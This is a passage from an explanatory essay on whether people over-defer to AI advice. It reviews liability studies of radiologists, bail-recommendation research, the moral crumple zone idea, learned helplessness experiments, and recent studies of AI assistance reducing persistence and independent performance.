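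Information about the AI's mistakes softened these judgments. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise imagine AI gets everything right.

A follow-up experiment by the same group suggests that the penalty for overriding the AI also depends on how much work the radiologist did. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a case in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Of the 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after.

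If real juries think as these participants did, a radiologist in a hurry risks more by overriding the AI than one who has time to read the scan twice. Time pressure could therefore encourage deference by making people more afraid of blame. Experiments with countdowns would miss this effect because their participants don't risk being sued.

### When the safer choice for the doctor is worse for the patient

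Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, argues that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. This can harm patients. Suppose a doctor and her software disagree about which of two treatments a patient needs, and the wrong one does serious harm. In such disagreements, the doctor is right 55% of the time and the software 45%.

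Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and that juries behave like the participants in the brain-bleed case, finding against the doctor 50% of the time if she followed wrong advice and 75% if she overrode right advice.

| What the doctor does in 1,000 disagreements | Patients harmed | Verdicts against her |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the software every time | 450 | about 338 |
| Follows the software every time | 550 | 275 |

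By following the software, she harms 100 more patients but loses about 60 fewer cases.

The conflict occurs only within a certain range. Let q be the chance that she is right when she and the algorithm disagree, a the chance of an adverse verdict after following wrong advice, and b the chance of an adverse verdict after overriding correct advice.

- Overriding is better for the patient if q > 0.5.
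- Following is safer for the doctor if qa < (1 − q)b, which means q < b ÷ (a + b).

With a at 0.5 and b at 0.75, following the algorithm is safer for the doctor as long as q is below 0.6. Her interest and the patient's conflict when she is between 50% and 60% likely to be right. Below 50%, following is better for both of them, and above 60%, overriding is. If she first makes an independent reading and jurors respond as they did in the follow-up experiment, b falls to 0.53 and the upper limit of the conflict range falls to about 51%, so the conflict almost disappears.

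The range is much wider when following wrong advice does no harm that anyone would sue over. If an AI wrongly flags a healthy scan, the patient has an unnecessary test and some anxious days, and a is close to zero. The radiologist is then almost always safer following the flag. Baird points out that patients bear the cost of the extra tests, as does everyone else through more expensive healthcare.

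This calculation affects a doctor's decisions only if she has some idea of the odds and cares about them, and the jury studies did not test whether doctors do. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors mechanically track their legal risk, and suggest that the law may instead affect decisions through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

### Judges with a recommendation to point to

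Bail hearings in Kentucky provide evidence that recommendations change real decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied judges deciding whether people should have to pay money to leave jail before trial. An algorithm was already scoring each person's risk of missing court or being arrested again when the study period began, and judges could see whether that risk was low, moderate or high. A June 2011 law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk.

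The reform makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the information behind it. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. People just above and just below this line posed similar risks, and judges could see both labels before and after the law, but only the people just below the line gained a recommendation. Albright could therefore measure how the gap between the two groups changed when the law took effect.

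The law also required judges to consider the risk label, which some had not done before. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, even though the algorithm could give judges almost no new information about them.

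Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be harsh, and a recommendation to release weakens that reason because the legislature takes some of the blame for a bad outcome.

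This fits the fourth premise well, but Albright inferred the motive from the decisions and did not measure blame or ask judges about it. The judges may also have deferred to the legislature's wishes out of respect, or found the recommended option easier to justify in a hearing that lasts minutes. The results count strongly against the idea that judges only learned something about the defendants, but they do not distinguish between these other motives.

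Elections provide another test because judges have more to lose from an unpopular mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges seem to have foreseen blame and acted on it, as the third and fourth premises require. But detention was also the tougher option, so they may have wanted to look tough and cared little about the algorithm. Either way, greater accountability made these judges follow the recommendation more often, although some propose it as a remedy for careless deference.

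### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite pattern, in which the human takes the blame for the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

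One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave too little weight to how automation had shaped their situation. Her cases show that accounts of an accident can understate the role of automation, but a handful of cases is too few to establish how often this happens.

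The Kentucky legislature had recommended release before any judge acted, so a judge who released someone could show that the decision complied with a public policy. The pilots had no such instruction to point to, because the autopilot had handed the aircraft back to them. A recommendation is most likely to protect a person who follows it when an authority has openly endorsed it. Operators are most likely to become a crumple zone when they are responsible for stepping in and the system fails or hands over control without much warning.

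Complex software may make the second outcome more likely, because when nobody can find the fault in the software, the person who clicked is the easiest to blame. *Hiding Behind Machines (2021)* points out that responsibility is harder to locate when human operators and autonomous agents share a decision, and that even designers cannot fully explain what some algorithms do.

A doctor's position is between the judge's and the pilot's, because the hospital chose the software but the decision is formally hers. The mock jurors in the brain-bleed case treated the radiologist partly like each. When she and the AI both missed the bleed, they blamed her almost as often as if she had worked alone, much as Elish would expect. Yet they blamed her far less often than when she had overridden a correct warning. Once a hospital has put the software on her screen, she can no longer work without it, and following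 it may well be safer for her than overriding it.

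## What learned helplessness is

The common account's last two claims, about repeated deferring and effort, are based on the theory of learned helplessness. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1960s to explain why some dogs did nothing to escape electric shocks. According to the theory, animals and people who experience events they cannot control come to expect that nothing they do will help, so they stop trying even when trying would work.

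The common account of learned helplessness depends on passivity carrying over from a situation people can't control to one they can. Suppose a hospital acts on its software's recommendations regardless of what its doctors write. A doctor there who stops studying heart traces has understood her situation correctly. If she moves to a hospital where her reading decides who gets a bed, and she still doesn't study the traces, she may have become helpless.

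### Dogs with and without control

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group received 64 shocks while strapped into a harness, and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the yoked group received shocks of the same strength and average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The remaining dogs received no shocks in the harness.

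A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments. In each trial, the lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock, which the dog could avoid or end by jumping over a barrier.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
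| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

In this experiment, the escape group and the yoked group received the same amount of shock, but only the yoked group did badly. The two groups differed in whether pressing the panel stopped the shocks, so lack of control must have caused the passivity. Without the escape group, pain, exhaustion or growing used to shocks could also have explained why shocked dogs did worse than unshocked ones.

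Some of the yoked dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then went back to enduring the next one. In untreated dogs, one successful jump reliably predicts more. Seligman and Maier suggested that the yoked dogs had trouble learning that jumping worked, even after it had ended a shock. In a later review, *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) distinguished effects on motivation, learning and emotion.

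A second experiment tested whether experience of control protects dogs against helplessness. Some dogs learned to jump the barrier before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. They pressed the useless panels more than untrained dogs did, and afterwards they jumped the barrier normally. Another group first received shocks in the box that jumping did not end, and this exposure without control gave them no protection.

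The passivity could be persistent or brief. Five of the six most passive yoked dogs failed on all ten trials when Seligman and Maier tested them again a week later. But in an earlier experiment by Overmier and Seligman, dogs that waited 48 hours between the harness and the box were not passive. Seligman and Maier suspected that a temporary emotional state was also involved, and that a first failure in the box could prolong it. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) found that repeatedly forcing already passive dogs to make the escape response helped.

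### Contingency

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depends on what someone does.

- Contingency = probability of the outcome if the person acts − probability of the outcome if she does not

For the yoked dogs it was zero, because a shock was as likely to stop whether they pressed the panel or not.

Suppose the software is right about 80% of patients at the hospital that always acts on its recommendation. In one month, the doctor studies 100 heart traces carefully and barely glances at 100 similar ones. About 80 patients in each group receive the right decision, so most of her patients do well regardless of what she does. The contingency between careful reading and a right decision is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

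Now suppose the hospital lets her overrule the software, and she catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns one in twenty of its correct answers. If she checks every patient, 86% receive the right decision, so the contingency is 0.06. If the software were right 92.3% of the time, her checks would lower accuracy to about 91.5%, and the contingency would be about −0.01. A very accurate system can therefore make checking almost pointless, even though the doctor has full power to overrule it. If she notices this and stops checking, her inference about this system is correct, but applying it to a less accurate system would be a problem.

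In the theory, an outcome is uncontrollable only if nothing the person could voluntarily do would change its probability. A doctor whose readings have no effect on a decision still has some control if she can phone a cardiologist who can change it.

### From shocks to noise and puzzles

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) adapted the experiment for 96 students, replacing the shocks with a loud tone. One group heard 30 tones that they could stop with a button. Another group heard 30 tones that the button did not affect, although Hiroto had told them they could do something to stop the noise. The rest went straight to the test, in which students could stop the tone by sliding a knob to one side on one trial and to the other side on the next.

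Students who had heard the inescapable tones failed to stop the noise on more than half of the 18 test trials. The failure rate was 13% for those who had controlled the earlier tones and 11% for those who had heard none. Students who generally believed that luck or other people controlled what happened to them were slower to respond, as were students who were told that the test was a guessing game.

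Hiroto matched the groups less carefully than Seligman and Maier had. The inescapable tones always lasted five seconds, while students with a working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds per trial. The extra noise could have worn down the students who couldn't stop it, though both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant.

In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) corrected this by giving matched students tones of the same length. They also tested whether helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another. In four experiments with 24 students each, the training used either noise or puzzles, and the test used either the knob or 20 scrambled words. In each puzzle, students had to work out which feature of some printed letters, such as colour or size, the experimenter had chosen as correct. In the insoluble puzzles, the experimenter had chosen no feature,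 said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule, and then told the students that their final answer was wrong.

Lack of control impaired later performance in three of the four experiments. Students who had heard inescapable noise were worse at unscrambling words, and students who had faced insoluble puzzles were worse at stopping noise. This transfer between tasks is the best evidence that people learned something general, because a habit of sitting through noise would not make anyone worse at word puzzles.

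The exception was insoluble puzzles followed by scrambled words. Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with 24 new students and four puzzles instead of three, and found an effect. In their abstract, they count all four combinations as successes, which makes the results sound more consistent than they were. Each group had only eight people, and all the participants knew that the training and the test belonged to the same experiment. Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that they did not know whether any helplessness carried over outside the laboratory.

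### How people explain a loss of control

People who fail usually wonder why, and the original theory ignored their answers. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, revised it to take account of three features of the explanations people give:

- An internal explanation concerns the person, while an external one would apply equally to other people in the same position.
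- A stable explanation will still hold in the future, while an unstable one may not.
- A global explanation covers many kinds of task, while a specific one covers only a few.

If a doctor feels that her readings of heart traces achieve nothing, the revised theory's predictions depend on how she explains this.

| Her explanation | Type | Where she is likely to stop trying | Loss of self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
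| "I'm not good enough to be a doctor" | Internal, stable, global | Across her work, for a long time | Yes |
| "I can't read heart traces" | Internal, stable, specific | With heart traces, for a long time | Yes |
| "I'm exhausted tonight" | Internal, unstable, global | Across her work, but only tonight | Yes |
| "This hospital ignores what doctors write" | External, stable, specific | With decisions at this hospital, for as long as she works there | No |

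Abramson and colleagues call helplessness personal when someone thinks that other people could succeed where she cannot, and universal when she thinks that nobody could. Personal helplessness involves low self-efficacy, which is a weak belief that one can do a given task. In the vicious circle described earlier, self-doubt keeps a person following a poor adviser. Under the revised theory, that self-doubt can become personal helplessness, but only if she also concludes that nothing she could do would improve the result.

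The revision explains some results that had puzzled researchers. Roth and Kubal had people fail at a task in one experiment and then take part in what appeared to be a separate experiment in the same building. People told that the first task predicted college grades well did worse on the second than people told it was just an experiment in learning. On the revised account, people who fail a test of general ability tend to explain the failure globally, and that explanation also applies to the next task. But Roth and Kubal did not record how people explained their failure, and Abramson and colleagues admit that they were fitting explanations to known results.

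### Passivity as the default

In 1967, Maier and Seligman argued that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions were useless. They reversed this theory in 2016, after decades of research on the brain. They now argue that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals instead learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) restates the new version.

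In the proposed mechanism, prolonged unpleasant stimulation strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a structure in the brainstem, and this activity produces the passivity and fear. If the animal can control the stimulation, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this and dampen the brainstem's response. Research on people suggests a similar mechanism. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) associates a sense of control with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the dorsal raphe nucleus.

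Both versions explain why the escape group did well and the yoked group did badly, but they differ on prevention. If people have to learn helplessness, shielding them from experiences of futility should prevent it. If passivity is the default, shielding them achieves little, because it teaches them nothing that would protect them when an uncontrollable event comes. They need to practice changing a bad situation through their own actions, as the dogs that first learned to jump the barrier had done.

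The reversal also makes the common account of deference harder to defend. Accepting a good recommendation is not a prolonged unpleasant event, so it should not set off the brainstem's response. An exhausting run of night shifts might, but then the shifts would be making the doctor passive, and her deference would be a symptom of that passivity. But three insoluble puzzles are hardly prolonged adversity either, and they still impaired students' performance. Expectations about whether effort will help may therefore matter more in people given puzzles than in dogs given shocks.

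### Success that does not depend on effort

When a doctor relies on good software, her patients mostly receive the right decision whether or not she works hard at it, so she does not experience a long series of failures. Seligman and Maier asked in 1967 whether rewards that arrive regardless of behaviour would also make animals slow to learn. The answer matters for any tool that gets good results for its user.

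The evidence is divided on whether uncontrollable good events cause helplessness. Abramson and colleagues cite experiments by Goodkin and by Welker in which such events reduced animals' motivation and ability to learn, and several experiments with similar results in people. They add that these events probably don't make people sad. They cite Benson and Kennelly (1976) as contrary evidence. In an earlier thesis, *Learned Helplessness*, Benson (1975) gave people insoluble problems and told some of them that every attempt was right and others that every attempt was wrong. Constant failure produced helplessness, but constant success did not.

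People who are always told they are right may believe they have solved the problem. They would then see a close connection between their effort and their success, although none existed. Abramson and colleagues mention research showing that people find it harder to notice that their actions don't affect the outcome when they are winning than when they are losing. If Benson's participants never noticed, their results show little about people who know their success is unearned. A doctor can see that the recommendation came from the software, so she is more likely than they were to notice that her success is unearned.

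But unlike the yoked dogs, she has an action that works. If she judges 70% of patients correctly alone and 80% when she follows the software, then following it has a contingency of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. She learns from experience that following the software gets better results than working alone. This could make her rely on it too much, or leave her unprepared when it is unavailable, but it is different from learning that nothing she does matters. She would be helpless in the theory's sense only if she concluded that her own effort is useless and carried that conclusion over to cases where her effort would help.

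People can also lose confidence without failing at anything or receiving unearned success. Langer and Benevento described this in *Self-Induced Dependence* (1978). Their participants first did a task well on their own. Some then worked as another person's assistant on a different task. Those assistants did worse than before when they returned to the original task.

Langer and Benevento propose that people infer from a lowly role that they are less competent. This explanation may fit some users of software better than the dog experiments do. A doctor whose job changes from making decisions to approving them might begin to doubt herself even if the software never shows her to be wrong. But participants in the experiment were subordinate to another person, and someone who thinks of software as her own assistant might draw the opposite conclusion.

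### Objections to the human experiments

Hiroto and Seligman's students who lacked control also failed, and failure alone might have impaired their later performance. They pressed a useless button and saw a red light after every tone, signaling that they had not stopped it. A comparison group listened to the same tones without trying to stop them and did well later. This rules out the noise itself as the cause, but not failure, because the comparison group had not failed at anything. Abramson and colleagues reply that Cohen, Rothbart and Phillips produced helplessness in people who did not feel that they had failed.

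Feinberg's *Drive as a Unifying Concept in Learned Helplessness* instead attributes learned helplessness to drive, the state of arousal that unpleasant events produce. In five experiments, the effects depended on how strongly the events aroused people, not on whether people could control them. If Feinberg is right, the human experiments show how stress affects performance and have little to do with control. The reversed theory also treats unpleasant events as the main cause, but it keeps the idea that control prevents the harm.

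People may also hold back to protect their self-esteem. A student who has failed several puzzles can avoid looking stupid by not trying hard at the next task, because another failure will then reflect low effort instead of low ability. This would explain a result by Tennen and Eller, who gave people insoluble problems and told them the problems were getting either easier or harder. Failing at supposedly easy problems is more embarrassing, and it led to worse performance on scrambled words. People who had failed at supposedly hard problems improved.

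Abramson and colleagues explain the same result through attributions, since failing at easy problems suggests a general lack of ability. According to their summary of an experiment by Klein and others, students who were not depressed did badly after insoluble problems whether they blamed themselves or the problems. Those who blamed the problems had no need to protect their self-esteem, so this finding favours helplessness over self-protection as the explanation. Yet the abstract of Klein's paper, *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), reports that depressed students improved strikingly when they blamed the problems. Self-esteem may therefore matter more for some people than for others.

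A third possibility is that students kept trying but looked for the wrong kind of answer. After several puzzles with no visible solution, they might reasonably have expected the next task to have an obscure one. They would then have tested complicated ideas about the scrambled words and overlooked the simple rule that all 20 had their letters in the same jumbled order. Hiroto and Seligman found that students in every group reported trying equally hard, which fits this explanation well but is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people give up. It also counts against the self-esteem explanation, because someone who wanted an excuse for failing would have had good reason to report low effort.

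Defenders of the theory can reply that the students who heard inescapable noise became worse at unscrambling words, even though they had no failed ideas about puzzles to carry over. But a student who tried and failed to find a way to stop a noise might also come to expect hidden tricks. A test that required persistence but no problem-solving would separate the explanations better.

Finally, several experiments found that people did better after a loss of control. Abramson and colleagues suggest that people sometimes try to reassert control once they leave the situation in which they felt helpless. This is plausible, but the theory can fit either result unless it specifies in advance when people will rebound and when they will give up.

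These disputes matter because the common account attributes helplessness to a belief that effort is futile. Hiroto and Seligman asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they could not solve the problem. Students without control averaged 4.4 for noise and 4.9 for puzzles, compared with 2.25 for students who had controlled the noise. But a belief can accompany poor performance without causing it. *The effects of expectations of loss of control*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, argues that researchers had never shown that perceiving a loss of control causes helplessness.

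### A checklist for telling helplessness apart

A doctor who used to study every heart trace may now accept the software's recommendations without looking at the trace. Learned helplessness could explain this, but so could lost skill, a wish to save effort, fatigue or reasonable trust in the software. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask what she thinks her effort achieves, watch her work without the software, and see what makes her start checking again.

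The researcher would also need a matched group, as in the dog experiments. Two groups of doctors could see the same recommendations and the same patient results, while only one group's decisions affected those results. If the doctors without control later tried less hard on a new task where effort improved the results, lack of control would be the likely cause.

| Why she stopped checking | What she believes about her own effort | What she does without the software | What would make her check again |
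|---|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness | It makes no difference, even where it does | Makes little attempt, or gives up early despite some success | Repeated experience of changing results through her own actions |
| Lost skill | It would help if she could still read traces well | Tries, but makes more mistakes than she used to | Practice |
| Saved effort | It helps, but not enough to be worth the time | Reads the traces about as well as before | Higher stakes or more time |
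| Fatigue | It would help if she were less tired | Does badly late in a shift and well after a rest | Rest |
| Reasonable trust | It adds little where the software is better than she is | Reads the traces carefully, because she has nothing better to follow | Evidence that the software is unreliable for patients like this one |

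## Whether AI assistance makes people stop trying

The last two claims in the common account are that repeated deferring teaches people that their own effort does not matter, and that this belief makes them defer more. For someone who works with an AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. Help from the AI loosens the link between her effort and the result.
2. She notices this.
3. Her belief that effort doesn't matter carries over to tasks she does without the AI.
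4. The belief makes her defer more the next time an AI is available.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, but AI help might still make people less persistent for some other reason. Most of the evidence comes from students and online workers using chat assistants, so it applies only loosely to a doctor reading ECGs.

### When effort stops paying

AI help can make people's results almost independent of their effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 beside the problem. The assistant already had the problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

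In one of the experiments, people without the assistant correctly answered about 83% of the final problems they attempted. Skipping a problem counts as getting it wrong, so the contingency between doing the arithmetic and getting the right answer, which is the difference in success rate between doing it and not doing it, is 0.83 − 0 = 0.83. With an assistant that is always right, a person can score 100% without doing any arithmetic. The contingency is then 0.83 − 1 = −0.17, so working the problem out alone is slightly worse than asking.

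Effort stops affecting the result only when the AI reliably does the whole task. A student who asks for a hint still has to finish the problem, and if the AI makes mistakes she can catch, checking its work improves her score. Whether effort matters also depends on which result she cares about. If she copies her homework from the AI, she gets the marks whether or not she thinks about it, but her effort still affects how well she can do in the exam. The premise that effort makes no difference is therefore true of some tasks and some results, and a student who applied it to her whole education would be wrong.

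### Whether people notice

People notice when work isn't really theirs. Lee, Yin and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 269 participants, cited in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* (2026). Participants did writing tasks like those in their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some copied AI-generated text, and some wrote a draft and then refined it with AI.

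According to Penn State, copying lowered people's feeling of ownership by nearly 20% and the meaning they saw in the work by 10%, while those who wrote a draft first gave ratings similar to those of people who worked unaided. HR Dive adds that copying lowered self-efficacy (confidence in doing the work without AI) by 10% but made people enjoy the task more and feel more satisfied with the result. Their self-efficacy stayed lower even after they went back to writing by themselves.

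These people were right to feel less ownership of the text, since they had not written it. Their loss of self-efficacy is closer to helplessness, but a person can doubt her writing and still believe that working harder would improve it. Their extra enjoyment also fits poorly with helplessness, which researchers first produced with shocks, loud noise and repeated failure.

Two other studies had similar results. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), reports that using AI reduced perceived meaning and ownership among 408 participants, and that high job satisfaction weakened the effect. Brookings describes an experiment in which 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands helped with a slogan to encourage people to drink more water. According to the study's title, meaning and effort declined when people thought AI had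 done the creative work. Someone who thinks the hardest part of a task is finished can sensibly put in less effort without believing that effort would fail.

Some people seem to treat an AI's abilities as their own and overlook its part in their success, according to research cited in *How self-efficacy influences Chinese university students' GenAI dependency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They see a strong link between their effort and their results, much like Benson's participants, who were told that every answer was right and did not become helpless. They are overconfident until they have to work alone, which may come as a shock.

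The evidence for the second premise is therefore mostly about authorship. Learned helplessness concerns how much people believe their effort changes the result, and none of these studies is known to have included a question about that.

### What happened when the assistant disappeared

Liu and colleagues tested whether getting help from AI affects what people do later without it. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. In each experiment, one group worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant, then lost access to it without warning. The comparison group never had AI. Both groups did the final three problems alone, and participants could skip any problem by clicking a button.

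The AI group had the assistant for 12 fraction problems in the first experiment, 11 fraction problems in the second, and five reading questions in the third. The reading questions were in the style of a college entrance test, and for each one people had to say how the writer of one short text would respond to another. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

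| | Experiment 1: fractions | Experiment 2: fractions | Experiment 3: reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed, AI group | 185 | 308 | 85 |
| People analysed, comparison group | 120 | 277 | 83 |
| Problems solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Problems solved, comparison group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Problems skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Problems skipped, comparison group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
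| Attempted problems solved, AI group | about 71% | about 79% | about 83% |
| Attempted problems solved, comparison group | about 83% | about 83% | about 90% |

(The last two rows follow from the others, because a skipped problem counted as unsolved.)

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It skipped significantly more in the first and third, but not in the second (p = 0.24). People in the AI group also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted, so giving up accounts for only part of their lower scores.

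The large effects in Experiment 1 are unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues chose whom to analyse. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. But the AI group had the assistant for those 12 problems, so people who could not do fractions could pass by copying its answers. The filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

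By a rough calculation, about 44 of the people who remained in the AI group would have failed the filter without help, assuming the two groups were alike at the start. If these 44 solved none of the final problems and the rest of the group did as well as the comparison group, the AI group would have solved about 56%, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues observed. This is an extreme case, since some of the 44 would probably have solved a problem or two, but it means that Experiment 1 alone can't show that AI help did any harm.

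Liu and colleagues designed Experiment 2 to fix this problem. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them. Together with failed attention checks, this removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems. It disappeared before the final problems so that both groups saw the screen change.

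With these corrections, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. A similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%). The best estimate from the fraction experiments is a small loss of performance and at most a small increase in skipping.

Experiment 3 gives better evidence on giving up, because it also tested people before the AI appeared and found a clear difference in skipping. But both groups skipped few of their final questions, about 20 of 255 in the AI group and two or three of 249 in the comparison group. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, which was still significantly higher than the comparison group's. They also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts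 in that time.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. These differences do not by themselves show that copying answers damages persistence or that asking for hints protects it.

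The results for people who never used the assistant cast doubt on this conclusion. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%, even though both groups had worked through the earlier problems by themselves. Access to an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so the people who chose to work alone were probably more able or more motivated from the start.

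The same may be true of people who asked for hints. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences among these groups on the three easy problems, but most people do well on such problems, so the results are weak evidence about who will persist with harder ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish cause. To find out whether hints protect people, researchers would have to randomly assign them to receive either hints or answers.

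### Nothing to gain from a right answer

Liu and colleagues told participants that they would be paid the same however many problems they solved. Wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that skipping a problem is a clear sign of low persistence, independent of ability, because anyone who wanted to try could do so without risk.

But skipping is probably related to ability, since people are more likely to skip problems they find hard. Participants also had a good reason to skip, because their payment was fixed and skipping was the fastest way to finish. They may have skipped fraction problems they knew they could solve, whereas the yoked dogs had a strong reason to act.

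A bonus for each right answer would help separate people who skip to save effort from people who skip because they think effort is useless, since only the first group would start trying once it paid. A bonus large enough to matter would also make the experiment more like a doctor's situation, because doctors have strong reasons to get their patients' treatment right.

### Other reasons for giving up

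Liu and colleagues report no measures of people's mood, self-efficacy or beliefs about their own control. Their results therefore show that AI help can change what people do afterwards, but not that it changed their beliefs about effort. At least four other explanations fit some of the results.

The simplest explanation is missed practice. While people in the AI group copied answers, those in the comparison group worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the final fraction problems was identical to an earlier one. People who had worked it out before should find it easier, and skip it less often, than people who had copied the answer. Missed practice also accounts for the AI group's extra mistakes on the problems it attempted. Liu and colleagues cite two other randomized studies that fit this explanation. Bastani and colleagues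 (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, and Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses after undergraduates did coursework with AI.

Missed practice explains the difference in skipping less well in the reading experiment. Five questions could teach someone how this type of question works, but they are probably too few to make an adult a much better reader. The difference may need another explanation.

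Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that answers in seconds changes people's idea of how long a task should take, so a minute of reading that once seemed normal feels slow. These people still believe that effort works, but they are less willing to make the effort. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never work unaided don't find out what they are capable of. This is closer to helplessness, because people who don't know their own ability may underestimate it and give up on problems they could solve, though they could just as easily overestimate it.

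Irritation could also have contributed. The instructions had said that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Someone who has typed "answer?" eleven times may be annoyed when the assistant disappears just after the hardest problems. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but losing three worked examples or a few reading tips is much less annoying than losing an assistant that solves the problems. Because the final problems came immediately after the assistant was removed, the experiments cannot show whether the effect would have outlasted the annoyance. Repeating them with a day's break before the final problems would test this.

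Lost skill is an unlikely explanation for a 15-minute session, since adults do not forget fractions that quickly, but it is more plausible over months of work. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors at several centres had used AI routinely for some months. Afterwards, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in significantly fewer of these examinations.

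This study is closer to the case of the doctor with the heart traces than any of the experiments with students, and the stakes were real. But it was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or which patients had examinations without AI. Margondai and colleagues warn that several of the studies they cite on lost abilities, including studies of this kind, cannot fully establish cause and effect.

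A lower detection rate also does not show why the doctors missed more. They may have lost skill, come to rely on the AI to point things out, or stopped believing that careful looking helped. Such findings are usually called "deskilling", a term that implies the first explanation without evidence for it over the other two.

People can also pick up an algorithm's patterns of judgment without losing skill or motivation. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's assessment of risk. Those who saw the assessment every time learned to imitate the algorithm's past predictions in their own first answers. A researcher who saw only that their judgments had become less independent might mistake this learning for a loss of effort.

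The third premise therefore has partial support. AI help can reduce what people do without it, at least for a few minutes, and in Lee and Yin's experiment it made people less confident that they could do the work alone. But the researchers who measured giving up did not measure beliefs about effort, so nobody knows whether one caused the other.

### Surveys that measure helplessness

In several surveys, students answered direct questions about helplessness. For *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, Cui and Khan (2026) surveyed 457 students at six Chinese universities, once each. Students who agreed more strongly with statements about depending on AI also tended to agree more strongly with statements about helplessness, such as "My academic performance doesn't improve however hard I study." The correlation was 0.58, which is high for two questionnaires about different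 things.

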